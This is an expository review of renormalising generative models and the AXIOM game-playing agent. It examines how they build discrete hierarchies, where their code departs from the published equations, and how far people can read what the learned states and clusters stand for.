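A magnet can be modelled as a grid of spins, each pointing up or down. A physicist can divide the grid into blocks of nine and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the nine do. In favourable cases, the coarser grid obeys equations of the same form as the original, with different numbers in them, so the physicist can repeat the step. This procedure, called renormalisation, removes details that matter only over short distances and keeps whatever governs the magnet as a whole. Friston and colleagues similarly require every level of their model to have states, paths and tables of the same kind, with only their sizes and numbers changing.

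The analogy with renormalisation in physics is fairly loose. Nine spins have 512 possible patterns, which the majority rule reduces to two. An RGM gives a separate state to every distinct pattern in its training data, so it saves space only because most possible patterns never occur. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the method from its code, calls it renormalisation in an "operational sense" and leaves a formal treatment to later work.

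### From pixels to symbols

Discrete tables need a finite list of values, so the program first turns pixels into symbols. It cuts each image into small patches and uses singular value decomposition to find, for each patch, a few patterns of light and dark that reproduce the training images well when added together in different amounts. It then rounds each amount to one of a few levels. For handwritten digits, the patches were about four pixels across, with up to 16 patterns each and seven levels per pattern. For film, a patch covers three colour channels and two successive frames, so one symbol can describe a small movement.

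The rounding loses some detail. It also means that even the lowest variables have no everyday names, since each one is something like "the amount of pattern 5 in patch 12".

### Two levels worked by hand

The remaining steps are easier to follow with four pixels that are already just 0 or 1. Call them a, b, c and d, and suppose a film repeats the same four frames twice:

| Frame | Left pair (a, b) | Right pair (c, d) | Left state | Right state |
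|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | (0,0) | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | (0,1) | (1,1) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 7 | (0,1) | (0,0) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 8 | (1,1) | (0,0) | 3 | 2 |

The left pair comes from an example in Zaghw and colleagues, and the right pair gives it a neighbour.

The program has to group the variables. In *From pixels to planning*, it joins neighbouring patches, four at a time. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information instead of assuming that neighbours belong together. The program calculates the mutual information between every pair of variables, then uses the leading eigenvector of the resulting table to give each variable a score. The highest-scoring variables form a group, which the paper limits to 32. The program then removes that group and repeats the procedure on the rest.

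With a maximum of two, c and d form the first group. They always match, so they share 0.69 nats. Pixels a and b then form the second group because only they are left. They share only 0.085 nats with each other, but each shares 0.22 nats with c, so a reader can't assume that a pixel shares the most information with the members of its own group. With a maximum of three, a and b would tie for the last place in the group with c and d, and rounding error could decide which one joined.

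Next, the program numbers the distinct patterns in each group. The left pair takes the values (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1), which become states 1, 2, 2 and 3. The pattern (1,0) never occurs, so it gets no state. The likelihood table records the pattern each state stands for.

The program then records which state follows which. A state can have only one successor in each path, so a state with two successors needs two paths. The left pair moves from 1 to 2, from 2 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. Path 1 holds all of these except the move from 2 to 3, which starts path 2 because path 1 already has a successor for state 2.

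For the right pair, the same rule produces one path on which the state stays the same and another on which it switches, so a reader could name them "stay" and "switch". But path 1 of the left pair contains two changes and a pause, which share only the fact that each was the first to follow its starting state. The same rule would explain the uneven transition tables in the Tower of Hanoi experiment.

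To build the next level, the program takes every second transition and passes up two facts about each group: the state in which the transition starts and the path it follows. These summaries become the data for level 2, and the program treats them just as it treated the pixels. The left and right summaries always change together, so they form one group. That group has only two distinct patterns:

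| Level-2 state | Left pair | Right pair | Frames it generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts in state 1, path 1 | starts in state 1, path 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | starts in state 2, path 2 | starts in state 2, path 1 | 3 and 4 |

At level 2 the film is 1, 2, 1, 2. One path is enough, since each state always leads to the other. The program stops because only one group remains. Two alternating states now stand for 32 pixel values, and anyone with the tables can recover all of them.

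### The links between levels

Two kinds of table connect the levels. D gives the starting state below, and E gives the path:

D(i, j) = P( lower level starts in state i | higher state is j )

E(h, j) = P( lower level follows path h | higher state is j )

D and E are the likelihood tables of the higher level, whose "observations" are summaries from the level below. In the example, each column of D and E has a single 1, and the second table above lists the positions of those 1s.

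Once the model is built, information flows through these links in both directions. Suppose blurred pixels favour left state 2 over left state 3 by two to one, while the higher level favours state 3 by nine to one. The combined odds are 4.5 to one for state 3, a probability of 82%. Someone inspecting only the lower level would find a confident belief that contradicts the pixels, and would have to look one level up to find out why.

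Levels also run at different speeds. When each state covers two steps of the level below, a state at level 3 covers four steps at level 1, and a state at level 5 covers sixteen. A higher level updates only after the level below finishes its steps, so its beliefs are about a stretch of time, and a reader can't match them to a single frame.

Each lower variable has only one parent, meaning that a single factor at the level above sets its starting state and path. This keeps the tables small. If a variable with 30 states had two parents with 50 states each, its table would need 75,000 entries, but with one parent it needs 1,500. The rule also gives a reader a clear route downwards. From any state, one can look up the states and paths it sets, then the states and paths those set, and so on until one reaches a picture or a short film. (The lowest patches overlap slightly, so a pixel may draw on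 more than one of them.)

As a result, two separate causes can't share a region of the image. In the published version of *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues discuss scenes where one object partly hides another. They point out that an RGM can generate such a scene without representing how many objects are in it, because it has learned what the pixels around the edge tend to look like. But nobody can use the model to work out what the scene would look like if the hidden object moved to the front, since it has no variable for the order of the objects.

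The toy game with moving shapes shows how much this matters for legibility. Its row, column and shape factors all affect every pixel, which the one-parent rule doesn't allow. An RGM that had seen still images of all the game's scenes would have a separate top-level state for each scene. That makes 243 states, compared with 21 in the factored model. A reader could display each state, but no variable would represent shape.

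### States defined by what recurred

An RGM makes the simplest part of naming a state easy, because you can always see what the state generates. But the program created the state because a pattern occurred in the training data, without testing whether the pattern was a natural unit. In the example, level-2 state 1 means "what happens in frames 1 and 2".

That meaning depends on where the recording starts. If the same film began one frame later, the program would pair frame 2 with frame 3 and frame 4 with frame 5. The left and right pairs would still show the same patterns, so the lowest states would stay the same apart from their numbering, but neither of the original level-2 states would survive. Someone who had named those two states "first half" and "second half" would have to work out new names for their replacements.

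The program can discard variables that stay constant, such as background pixels, because they carry no information about anything else. The model is smaller because these variables get no states, but a reader then can't tell from its states what the agent takes the background to be.

Zaghw and colleagues note that a trained model doesn't automatically add a state for a new pattern. Small starting counts, again 1/16 for the digits, allow imperfect matches to existing states. Suppose the left pair now shows (1,0), which it never did in training, and that its three states were equally probable beforehand. The pattern differs by one pixel from states 1 and 3 and by two from state 2, so the model gives about 49% each to states 1 and 3 and 3% to state 2. This looks like uncertainty between two familiar scenes, although the scene is new. Low evidence is again the better clue, since (1,0) is about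 nine times less probable under the model than (0,0). Friston and colleagues call such models "necessarily brittle" when events occur that weren't seen before.

Further training can refine the tables, but the resulting counts need careful reading. At this stage the program treats each update as a choice. It compares the table with and without the usual addition to the tallies, and scores both versions by expected free energy:

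G(a) = − I(o ; s) − E( ln P(o | c) )

I is the mutual information between outcomes and states, and the last term is the same preference term as in the score for actions. The program uses the two scores to calculate a probability q of accepting the update, then adds q times the usual amount. An observation that would lower the mutual information, or that goes against the agent's preferences, may therefore add little or nothing. After such training, a reader can no longer treat the tallies as a plain record of how often things happened.

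### Rebuilding the method from its code

Until recently, anyone who wanted this much detail had to read the original code. Friston and colleagues had published compact equations, but many of the decisions existed only in MATLAB routines inside SPM, a software package for analysing brain images. In 2026 Zaghw and colleagues, including Friston and Da Costa, published a step-by-step account of the method and a Python translation of the relevant routines. *Supplementary Material for Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026) contains the longer derivations.

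To check the Python translation, the researchers treated the MATLAB program's output as correct. They gave both programs the same inputs and compared the numbers, the shapes of the tables and the names of the fields. Most numbers had to agree to within about one part in ten million. For long runs, they also compared intermediate results to trace any mismatch to the step that caused it. When a run involved random choices, the Python program replayed those from the MATLAB run.

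All the tests passed. The paper says that the translation reproduces three demonstrations, but it names only two of them. In one, a simulated drone looks around a three-dimensional scene with a moving object, and the program builds a hierarchy from the resulting sequences of states. In the other, the program learns a simplified version of Pong from random play.

The one informative exception was the Pong-like game, where Python did its own grouping and matched 51 of MATLAB's 58 groups. The agent still behaved in the same way. The researchers call the ordering of groups in the drone scene "degenerate", which usually means that several orderings score equally well, as a and b did in the four-pixel example. They don't say whether the other seven groups had different members or only came in a different order, which would be a harmless renumbering. If the members differed, two faithful versions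 of one program would have built some states that stand for different things, and nobody could have detected this from the agent's behaviour.

### Where the code departs from the equations

Two programs with identical tables can compute different beliefs, so anyone inspecting an agent has to know which calculations it runs. Zaghw and colleagues found several places where the SPM routines differ from the published equations.

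One difference concerns uncertainty about the tables. To judge how well a state explains an observation, the equations average the logarithm of its probability over everything the table's entry might be, while the code averages the probability first and then takes the logarithm:

Equations: E( ln A )

Code: ln E( A )

The gap between the code and the equations can be very large in a newly built model. If a state with one training example and starting counts of 1/16 is shown a pixel of the wrong colour, the code gives that pixel a probability of 1 in 18, while the equations treat it as if its probability were about 1 in 10 million. For the unfamiliar pattern (1,0), state 2 would keep its 3% under the code but fall almost to zero under the equations.

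The two calculations nearly agree when all the relevant counts are large, such as 100 and 100. When they disagree over a single observation, the code is closer to Bayes' rule, which uses the average probability. The code's departure from the published equations therefore isn't necessarily a defect, but someone who used those equations to predict how the agent would react to a smudged pixel could be badly wrong.

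The code also departs from the equations by normally using filtering, which relies only on past and present observations. The equations describe smoothing, in which later observations can change beliefs about earlier moments. Suppose a blurred frame leaves states 1 and 2 equally probable, and the next frame clearly shows state 3. Only state 2 leads to state 3, so smoothing would conclude that the blurred frame was state 2. A filter's record of that frame stays at 50–50 unless the program replays the episode afterwards. The filtered record is the right one for explaining why the agent acted as it did at the time, though the smoothed record is a better guide to what happened.

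The code also discards uncertainty while it builds the hierarchy. The equations allow a level to pass up a belief such as 60% for state 2 and 40% for state 3, but the construction routine passes up only state 2. The finished model does pass probabilities between its levels, so a reader who sees them may not realise that the states came from all-or-nothing decisions.

Those decisions also depend on when two uncertain patterns count as the same. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston and colleagues mark every pair of patterns less than one nat apart, then give patterns with the same set of marks the same state. As the formula stands, an extra example can split an existing state. If X and Y are the only patterns and are close together, they share a state. If a pattern Z is added that is close to Y but not to X, all three have different sets of marks and each gets its own state, even though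 X and Y are no less alike than before.

The code does not compare models, and of its departures from the equations, this one matters most for what the states mean. Under the equations, a model should gain a state when the evidence and the expected free energy together favour adding it. Friston and colleagues argue that a shortcut is enough, because the mutual information between states and outcomes is as high as possible if every state has a unique column in the likelihood table. The routine therefore gives each distinct pattern a state without calculating any evidence. Zaghw and colleagues describe this as an approximation to model selection, "not a literal execution" of it.

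The shortcut can turn noise into states. If each pixel in an otherwise constant patch of 16 black or white pixels has a 1% chance of appearing flipped in any frame, the patch will show about 27 different patterns over 1,000 frames, and exact matching would give each one a state. These states raise the mutual information, because each identifies exactly which pixels flipped. But a comparison of model evidence would favour a single state with slightly unreliable pixels, since the flips are independent and the 26 extra states capture no real structure. In practice, rounding the patches and pooling similar patterns will remove some of the noise, and Bayesian model reduction can merge states later, as it does in the Pong-like game. Still, a reader can't assume that a state in a newly built RGM has passed any test of whether the data justify it.

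### What a faithful copy can establish

Zaghw and colleagues say their tests establish "fidelity to the SPM reference, not independent validation". If the original groups variables badly or treats noise as structure, a perfect translation will do the same. Replaying MATLAB's random choices was a sensible way to check the translation, but the close match doesn't show whether a fresh run would find the same states. The researchers also didn't compare the discovered states with known causes, and they list tests against other methods as future work.

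The Python version makes such tests easier to run. Someone could build an RGM from a film whose causes are known, rebuild it after starting the film one frame later or changing the maximum group size, and count how many of the higher states reappear.

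## What the hierarchies learned from images, film and sound contain

In *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues built RGMs from handwritten digits, three short films, a recording of birdsong and some jazz piano. The peer-reviewed version appeared in June 2025, about a year after the preprint, with the same results. Apart from the digit labels, nobody gave these models a list of the right states, so they show fairly well what the construction routine produces from ordinary recordings.

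### Ten digits and 130 pictures

The researchers enlarged every digit to 32 by 32 pixels, smoothed it and turned small patches into symbols. Level 1 of the model has 16 groups of pixels, level 2 has one group for each quarter of the image, and level 3 covers the whole image. To build these levels, they used only the first 13 images of each digit, because they assumed there are about a dozen ways of writing each digit. Each of these 130 images became a state at level 3. Level 4 has ten states, one per digit. It is the easiest level to read, but the program did not discover it, since the researchers supplied it along with the labels.

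At this stage each level-3 state stands for a single training image in its rounded form. This saves nothing at level 3, where 130 images need 130 states. Patterns recur mostly lower down. The 16 small groups seem to have about a thousand states between them, roughly half of the 2,080 they would need if no pattern ever came back. The four quarters seem to have about 500, close to their maximum of 520, so hardly any quarter of an image occurred twice. (The level numbers in the paper don't quite match these counts, so assigning them to groups and quarters is an inference from the totals.)

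The researchers then added the small starting counts and showed the model 10,000 training images once each. The model learned from only about 2,000 of them, or about 15 for each of its 130 states, because the learning rule favours updates that make the tables more informative. The state that began as the fourth 7 in the file now stands for a blend of that 7 and the images the model matched to it, so a name based on the original picture may no longer fit.

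The trained model inferred the right digit for 95.1% of 1,000 test images, slightly below the 96% for the earlier model with separate writing styles. It was right on 99.8% of the half with the higher model evidence, which implies about 90.4% on the other half, so low evidence is again a useful warning that the model may be wrong. But the 99.8% isn't comparable with ordinary test scores, because most classifiers would do better if they could skip the half of the images they found hardest. Friston and colleagues describe the test images as unseen in their text, but their caption to the results refers to the 10,000 training images, so it's unclear which images were used.

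VERSES (2024), the company that employed nine of the ten researchers, announced the result under the headline "99% accuracy with 90% less data", but explained in the announcement that the figure comes from a subset. The company also listed explainability among the problems that RGMs address, and said the findings needed further validation.

No experiment in the paper measures explainability. Friston and colleagues also decline to benchmark their examples, on the grounds that active inference aims to maximise model evidence. That position is coherent, but they don't use model evidence to compare 13 examples per digit with, say, 20, so the number of states at level 3 remains an assumption about handwriting that they made beforehand.

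### Reading a state by generating from it

Friston and colleagues show what a state means by displaying the image it generates. They also plot "projective fields", which show the part of the image that a state affects. To plot a field, they set every variable to its first state to get a baseline image, switch one variable to another state, and subtract the baseline from the result. At levels 3 and 4 the differences spread across the whole image, while at levels 1 and 2 they stay in one area. The researchers compare this progression with the visual cortex and call it an emergent property of the model. The shapes of the fields depend on the data, but their size follows largely from the design, because the program grouped neighbouring patches before it learned any states, and a low-level state can affect little beyond its own group.

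A projective field also depends on the baseline. A state that produces a slanted stroke shows up as a stroke when compared with a blank patch, but as a slant when compared with an upright stroke. A reader who sees only one comparison could give the state a name that describes only part of its effect.

Names don't carry over from one part of the image to another either. The researchers could have made all the groups share one set of patterns, as convolutional neural networks do with their filters, but didn't because the edges of the images vary less than the centre. A horizontal stroke is therefore one state in one group and an unrelated state in the next, so a reader has to recognise it again in each group.

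Generating an image from a state also does not show which observations would lead the model to infer that state. Suppose a state generates a thick 7 with a crossbar. To find out whether the thickness or the crossbar matters more, one could show the model a thin 7 with a crossbar and a thick 7 without one, and see which it assigns to that state. Friston and colleagues come closest to such a test when they display some of the model's mistakes, each next to the image the model predicted, so a reader can at least see what the model mistook the digit for.

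### Recordings cut into equal lengths

For a film, each top-level state is an event, meaning a short stretch of the recording. Sound works in much the same way. The researchers measured the energy in each frequency band during each short interval and treated the resulting chart as an image.

The settings determine how long an event lasts. In the films, the lowest level covers two frames at a time, and each further level doubles that. Dividing the length of a recording by the length of an event gives the number of stretches that the program had to describe:

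| Recording used to build the model | Length | One event | Stretches | Events in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove flapping its wings | 64 frames | 4 frames | 16 | 8 |
| Ball on a chaotic path | 512 frames | 8 frames | 64 | 64 |
| Robin on a branch | 128 frames | 8 frames | 16 | 16 |
| Crossbill calling | about 8 seconds | about 1 second | 8 | 8 |
| Jazz piano | about 36 seconds | 2.24 seconds | 16 | 16 |

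In every case but the dove, the model has as many events as the recording has stretches. The chaotic path, for instance, has 64 events because of the film's length and the choice of eight-frame blocks. A film twice as long would probably have produced nearly twice as many.

The dove is different because its second wingbeat reused the eight events of the first. Those events form a loop, and a reader could reasonably call them phases of a wingbeat. The two wingbeats must have matched very closely. The dove is digital, and Friston and colleagues give the clip's length as 32 frames in one place and 64 in another, so the second wingbeat may simply be the first played again.

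A filmed robin repeats itself less exactly. The model divides the film into 16 equal stretches, whereas most people would divide it where the robin lands on a branch, feeds, preens and flies away. The researchers remark that the robin repeated stereotyped behaviours, but the model evidently did not treat any two stretches as the same, since there are as many events as stretches. One likely reason is that the stretches start at fixed times, so two similar pecks won't match if they begin at different points in their stretches.

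### Bars, calls and phrases

The jazz model has the most familiar units, because each of its 16 events is one bar of music. (Friston and colleagues describe the recording as two minutes long, but 16 bars of 2.24 seconds last about 36 seconds.) A musician could easily name these events and could probably describe what happens in each.

However, the researchers chose time bins that each covered a quarter of a bar, and two doublings made each event one bar long, so the program did not have to find the bar lines. With bins of exactly half a second, each event would last two seconds and the same recording would contain 18 of them. The fifth event would begin eight seconds in, more than halfway through the fourth bar. The model might still reproduce the music well, but its events would not match the bars.

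After building the model, the researchers trained it on a succession of musical segments. It learned that the last bar could lead either to the first bar or to one in the middle. They give this middle bar as the eighth in one place and the ninth in another, but the ninth is more likely because they describe the generated music as alternating eight-bar sequences. Eight-bar sections are common in jazz, so the result makes musical sense. But the model has no state that represents a section. A reader would have to find the sections by following the transitions from bar to bar, and the possible transitions depend on which segments the researchers played.

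The birdsong model has no single state for a call, the unit that matters most to a listener. The crossbill makes two calls, the second longer and louder towards the end, with a low background rumble between them. The model has eight events of about a second each, so a call spans several events and some events are partly rumble.

Its transition table could also mislead. The first seven events each lead to the next, but the eighth can lead to any event with equal probability because the recording ended there, so the program had no data on what comes next. Friston and colleagues explain this, and mention that they could have made the model return to the first event instead. Someone who saw only the table might conclude that crossbills call in a fixed order and then start again at random. Friston and colleagues also write that the generated song is "indistinguishable from a bird" making varied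 calls, but they report no listening test.

### Sixty-four pieces of chaos

Of these recordings, only the film of the ball has a known set of causes. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations that give a simplified description of convection. Their solution circles one of two centres for a while, then switches to the other, and tiny differences in the starting point soon make the switches unpredictable. Friston and colleagues simulated these equations with some random noise and used the first two variables as the position of a white ball. They built the model from the first 512 frames and used the next 512 to learn how often each event led to another.

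They then gave the model 128 frames from its training film, blurred the next 128 until they carried almost no information, and let it generate frames of its own. The generated motion looked plausibly chaotic. The researchers conclude that the model keeps the essential structure of the original system, but they don't report comparing the two numerically, for example by how often the ball changes sides.

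None of the 64 events has an everyday name. A reader could display each one, note where the ball is and sort the events into "left" and "right". The transition table would then show from which events the ball can switch sides. The reader would have to do this sorting because the model has no variable for which side the ball is on.

The original description is also much shorter. It has three equations and three constants, each with a physical interpretation, while the model has a 64-by-64 table. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that turning a continuous system into discrete states can lose the physical meaning of its parameters. They suggest learning the discrete structure first, then replacing its tables with ones based on rates of change, but they don't try this in the paper.

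### Remembering and predicting

The top level of each of these models is small enough to survey. Even the 64 events and the transitions among them would fit on a large sheet of paper. The lower levels are harder to survey; the digit model's small groups, for example, have a thousand or so states.

Nobody has reported whether a new run would learn the same structure. Neither the Friston and colleagues preprint nor the published version compares models built from different samples or with different block lengths. Another 13 images of each digit would produce another 130 states, and only the ten labels at the top would be sure to recur. It would be more useful to know whether the two sets cover similar styles of writing. The later Python translation by Zaghw and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they don't name the digits among their demonstrations.

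The models made some impressive predictions, but the researchers tested the robin, birdsong and jazz models on excerpts from the recordings used to build them, and apparently did the same with the dove model. A model that has stored eight events needs only to identify which one it is observing, and can then recall the rest. When shown only one quarter of the picture, the dove model filled in the other three by the sixth frame. The robin model kept tracking the bird through four missing frames. The birdsong model recognised the second call as soon as it began, and the jazz model synchronised with the piano almost at once.

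Two of the models did more than reproduce the data they were built from. The digit model classified new images, and the chaos model used its 64 events to describe 512 further frames. For the other sequences, the tests show good recall but not how the events would apply to a different robin or another pianist.

No person took part in any of these tests, but suppose a reader named the birdsong events "first second" through "eighth second". They could predict the order in which the model generates its song almost perfectly, up to the random jump after the eighth event, so by that measure the model is very easy to read. But the names refer to one recording. If the model were given a recording of a different crossbill, a reader who knew event 5 only as "the fifth second" would have little idea when the model would infer it.

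## Agents that learn a game and its structure together

An agent learning a game needs states that cover positions it has never seen as well as those it has, because its own actions change what it sees next and soon take it into new positions. A model of birdsong, by contrast, can work with states that refer to a single recording.

The agent in *AXIOM* builds most of its model while it plays. At the start of each game, the model doesn't specify how many objects there are, how they move or what earns points. After 10,000 steps, or about half an hour on one graphics processor, a person can partly read the model.

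### Four mixtures

AXIOM consists of four mixture models. A mixture model explains data as coming from several clusters, called components. All four can add components during play, up to a maximum that the designers chose:

| Mixture | What one component stands for | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | An object on the screen | 32 |
| Identity | A type of object | 32 |
| Transition | A kind of motion | 500 |
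| Recurrent | A kind of situation, with the motion and reward that go with it | 5,000 |

The slot mixture finds objects by grouping nearby pixels of similar colour. It represents each pixel as five numbers, three for colour and two for position. The agent then describes each group with ten numbers: its position, velocity, colour, width and height, and a counter for how long it has been out of sight.

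The identity mixture sorts these objects into types by colour, width and height. Whatever the agent learns about one red car then applies to every red car.

The transition mixture holds the kinds of motion. Each is a linear equation,

x′ = Dx + b

where x is the object's ten numbers now, x′ is what they will be one step later, and D and b are fixed numbers that define the motion. A ball in free flight follows one equation and switches to another when it bounces. All objects share the same list of equations.

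The recurrent mixture determines which equation applies. Its components can be thought of as interaction clusters. Each cluster combines an object's type, position and velocity with the type and direction of the nearest other object, the player's action, the motion that follows and the reward. In Cross, where the player has to cross eight lanes of traffic, one cluster might describe the yellow player moving up with a red car just ahead, then jumping back to the bottom of the screen and losing a point. To predict what happens next, the agent finds the clusters that fit the current situation and looks up the motion and reward they contain.

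AXIOM plans by trying out sequences of actions in its model. At each step it tries 512 sequences, each 32 steps long, and picks the one with the best combination of expected reward and expected information gain about the interaction clusters.

### When a component appears and when it goes

For each new data point y, the agent scores every existing component by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to y. It adds a new component if

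highest score < ln p₀(y) + ln α

where p₀(y) is the probability under an empty component and α plays the same part as in the Chinese restaurant process. Unlike in that process, though, the score as printed ignores how many observations a component already has, so popular components have no advantage.

In the experiments, the researchers set a fixed threshold for each mixture. The threshold for motion is very strict: an equation has to predict an object's next state to within about 0.006 on a scale where the screen is 2 wide, which is about half a pixel. This figure leaves out a constant term, because no equation could ever pass if it were included. Two equations may therefore differ by less than a player would notice. But an equation never changes once the agent has added it, so a name such as "ball in free flight" can't go out of date.

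The agent tries to merge interaction clusters every 500 frames, or about 20 times in a game of 10,000 steps. It samples up to 2,000 of the clusters in use and looks for pairs in which each cluster would fit the other's data well. It merges a pair by adding their counts and subtracting the prior counts once, so that they aren't included twice. The agent keeps the merger if the model predicts the reward and the next motion at least as well as before, and otherwise undoes it.

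Merging is a form of Bayesian model reduction, but this test differs from the formula for Dirichlet counts. The agent runs it on data generated from its own model, so a merger that passes preserves the agent's predictions, whether or not they are right. The test also uses only motion and reward, so the surviving clusters are more likely to differ in what happens next, which should help a reader.

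It is harder to say how many interaction clusters survive merging, because the paper shows their number only as a curve for one game, Explode, where it falls sharply. The published model sizes, between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, allow a rough estimate. One cluster takes at most about 630 numbers, of which 500 are for the possible motions, and the other three mixtures together take fewer than 60,000. The smallest model would therefore contain at least 380 clusters and the largest at least 2,400. This assumes that the sizes refer to models after merging and count each number once. If the estimate is even roughly right, a reader could not examine the whole model and has to choose which clusters to look at.

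### Ten games

The researchers tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they created with the help of a large language model. The games resemble classics such as Pong, Breakout and Freeway but use plain, single-coloured shapes, and the researchers designed each one so that people could learn it within minutes. Players gain one point for a success and lose one for a failure.

They compared AXIOM with two neural-network agents that learn from relatively little data. BBF learns which actions pay off without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 learns a neural model of the game and uses that. Each agent played every game for 10,000 steps with ten different random seeds. The table gives the average total reward, along with the results for AXIOM without merging and without information gain:

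| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
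| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

In the results reported in *AXIOM*, the agent has the highest average reward in six games and ties for the highest in two, but on Cross and Drive it comes below both BBF and DreamerV3. These figures don't support the paper's statement that the agent's average reward is higher than or on a par with that of both rivals in every game. At least two of the gaps are too big to put down to chance. The agent trails DreamerV3 on Cross by about 3.5 standard errors and BBF on Drive by about five.

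A variant of AXIOM does beat both rivals on Cross and Drive, scoring −18 and −22. In that variant, the researchers set the distance at which objects can affect each other instead of letting the agent learn it, and that distance needs tuning for each game.

AXIOM's large leads on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are still impressive, particularly since it is a fraction of the size of BBF, which has 6.5 million parameters, and DreamerV3, which has 420 million. The comparison measures speed of learning, though. Given 100,000 steps on Hunt, BBF reached the score that AXIOM had reached in 10,000, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. On Gold, both improved but scored below AXIOM.

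### What merging does

Merging makes the biggest difference on Gold and Hunt, where the score falls by about three quarters without it. In both games the player can move freely around the screen. An agent that picks up a coin forms a cluster for that place only, and it needs to merge several such clusters before it can expect a reward from a coin somewhere else. Merging also helps a reader, because one cluster for "player touches coin" is easier to name than dozens that each cover a small patch of grass.

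On Cross, merging lowers the score, and the researchers explain why by plotting the clusters on the screen. With merging, one long cluster covers moving up the road without a collision. The agent visits that cluster often and soon has little to learn from it, so it seeks information by running into different cars. Without merging, every position on the road has its own small cluster. The positions near the top stay unfamiliar, so the agent is drawn to them, which helps it get across.

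The version without information gain scores best on Cross, at −7, because after a few collisions it expects only losses from the road and stops trying to cross. The cluster plot shows that the agent has explored only the bottom of the road, whereas the total rewards alone might suggest that it had learned the game best.

This is a useful example of someone explaining an agent's behaviour from the structure it discovered. But when the researchers interpreted the plots, they already knew how the agents had behaved, so we can't tell whether they could have predicted it from the clusters alone. The example also shows that a cluster's extent depends heavily on when merging happens. The researchers say that merging too early can hurt learning, and leave the best schedule as an open question.

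### How much of the model people can read

The paper's main interpretability example is Impact, a version of Breakout in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The researchers took one moment in the game and drew the course of play the agent predicted over the next 32 steps. The drawing is easy to follow because it shows coloured objects moving across the screen.

Much of that ease comes from the variables the designers named, which would be readable even if the agent had learned nothing. But the imagined path depends on the equations and clusters the agent discovered, so a person can use the drawing to check what the agent expects. If the imagined ball passed through the paddle, for instance, a person could tell that something was wrong with the model, but not which cluster was responsible.

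The researchers also plotted the clusters that predict a reward in green and those that predict a loss in red. A red cluster at the bottom of the screen marks where the player loses a point by missing the ball. The meaning of this discovered cluster is obvious, and merging helped produce the cluster by combining separate misses into one general expectation.

This is only one game, though, and reward is the easiest feature to use when choosing clusters to display. Most clusters in such a model probably describe ordinary movement with no reward. The paper doesn't report how many of those a person could name. It gives rewards for ten seeds but doesn't compare the clusters from those runs, so we don't know whether the same clusters form each time. The researchers conclude that merging reveals the minimal set of dynamics needed for optimal performance, which makes the agent's decisions "transparent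 and robust". They don't test whether the set is minimal, and a greedy search through sampled pairs doesn't guarantee that it is.

### Repairing the agent after a change of colours

A better test of whether people can read a model is whether they can use what they read to change what the agent does. In another experiment, the researchers changed the appearance of the games after 5,000 steps. When they turned squares into circles and triangles, AXIOM played much as before. This makes sense because the agent records shape only as width and height, so a circle looks similar to a square of the same size.

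Changing the colours disrupted AXIOM more. In Explode, the player moves a bucket to catch bombs dropped by a bomber. After the change, AXIOM created new types for the bucket and the bombs, and assigned the bomber, which was now yellow, to the type that had represented the bucket. The agent had to learn how the new types behaved, and its performance often dropped before it recovered.

Anyone who had named these types before the change would misread them afterward. The type they had called "bucket" would now represent the bomber, even though its number was the same and the agent was again playing well.

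The researchers then repeated the colour change, but when it happened they made the identity mixture sort objects by width and height alone. In Explode, this restored the right types and removed the drop in performance. It made no difference in Hunt or Fruits, where some objects that add points have the same shape as objects that subtract them.

By the four tests, this is the best evidence in the paper. The researchers knew what part of the model did, changed that part, and saw the expected effect. The exceptions fit too, since anyone who understood the identity mixture could have predicted that the repair would fail where shapes coincide. But the repair needed only the colour variables, which the designers had named, and the knowledge that colours had changed, so nobody had to interpret a discovered cluster.

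The researchers acknowledge that they designed AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects themselves. They hope future versions will learn such assumptions from data, which would let the method handle games like those on the Atari console. Learning the assumptions would also remove the labels that make the current agent easy to read.

### Learning from the successful moments of random play

A renormalising generative model doesn't have AXIOM's built-in objects. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues built one that plays a simple version of Pong. They let a player move at random for roughly 21,000 frames and kept about 1,000 frames without misses as training data. The program turned these into a hierarchy of events, as it did for the films.

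The model then predicts how the game will continue, and the agent chooses the actions that make those predictions come true. The training data contains only sequences without misses, so the model predicts good play even though the original player acted at random. Friston and colleagues describe this as learning expert play in one shot.

The selection accounts for much of the result, and it also affects which states the model can contain. Suppose the ball comes down in one of five columns, a random player's paddle is in one of the same five, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. The ball's position then gives no information about the paddle's. If we keep only the hits, five combinations remain, and the ball's position determines the paddle's exactly. The mutual information between the two positions rises from zero to 1.61 nats.

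The ball and paddle are separate causes in the game, but in the selected data they look like a single cause. A program that gives each distinct pattern a state would need only five states, such as "ball and paddle in column 3". Those states are easy to read, and a model of the whole game would have more of them. But the program's model would have no variable for the paddle alone and, because the researchers removed the misses, no state for a miss.

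### Growing a model and cutting it back to its goals

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* makes this kind of selection part of the learning procedure, instead of having a program pick out good play beforehand. Friston and colleagues let the agent learn in three phases, which they illustrate with a small arcade game.

The agent first moves its paddle left or right at random, and the program uses the results to group the variables that belong together. It does this before it selects for success, so the five-column problem shouldn't affect the grouping. The researchers suggest that one factor might come to represent the ball's position and another the paddle's.

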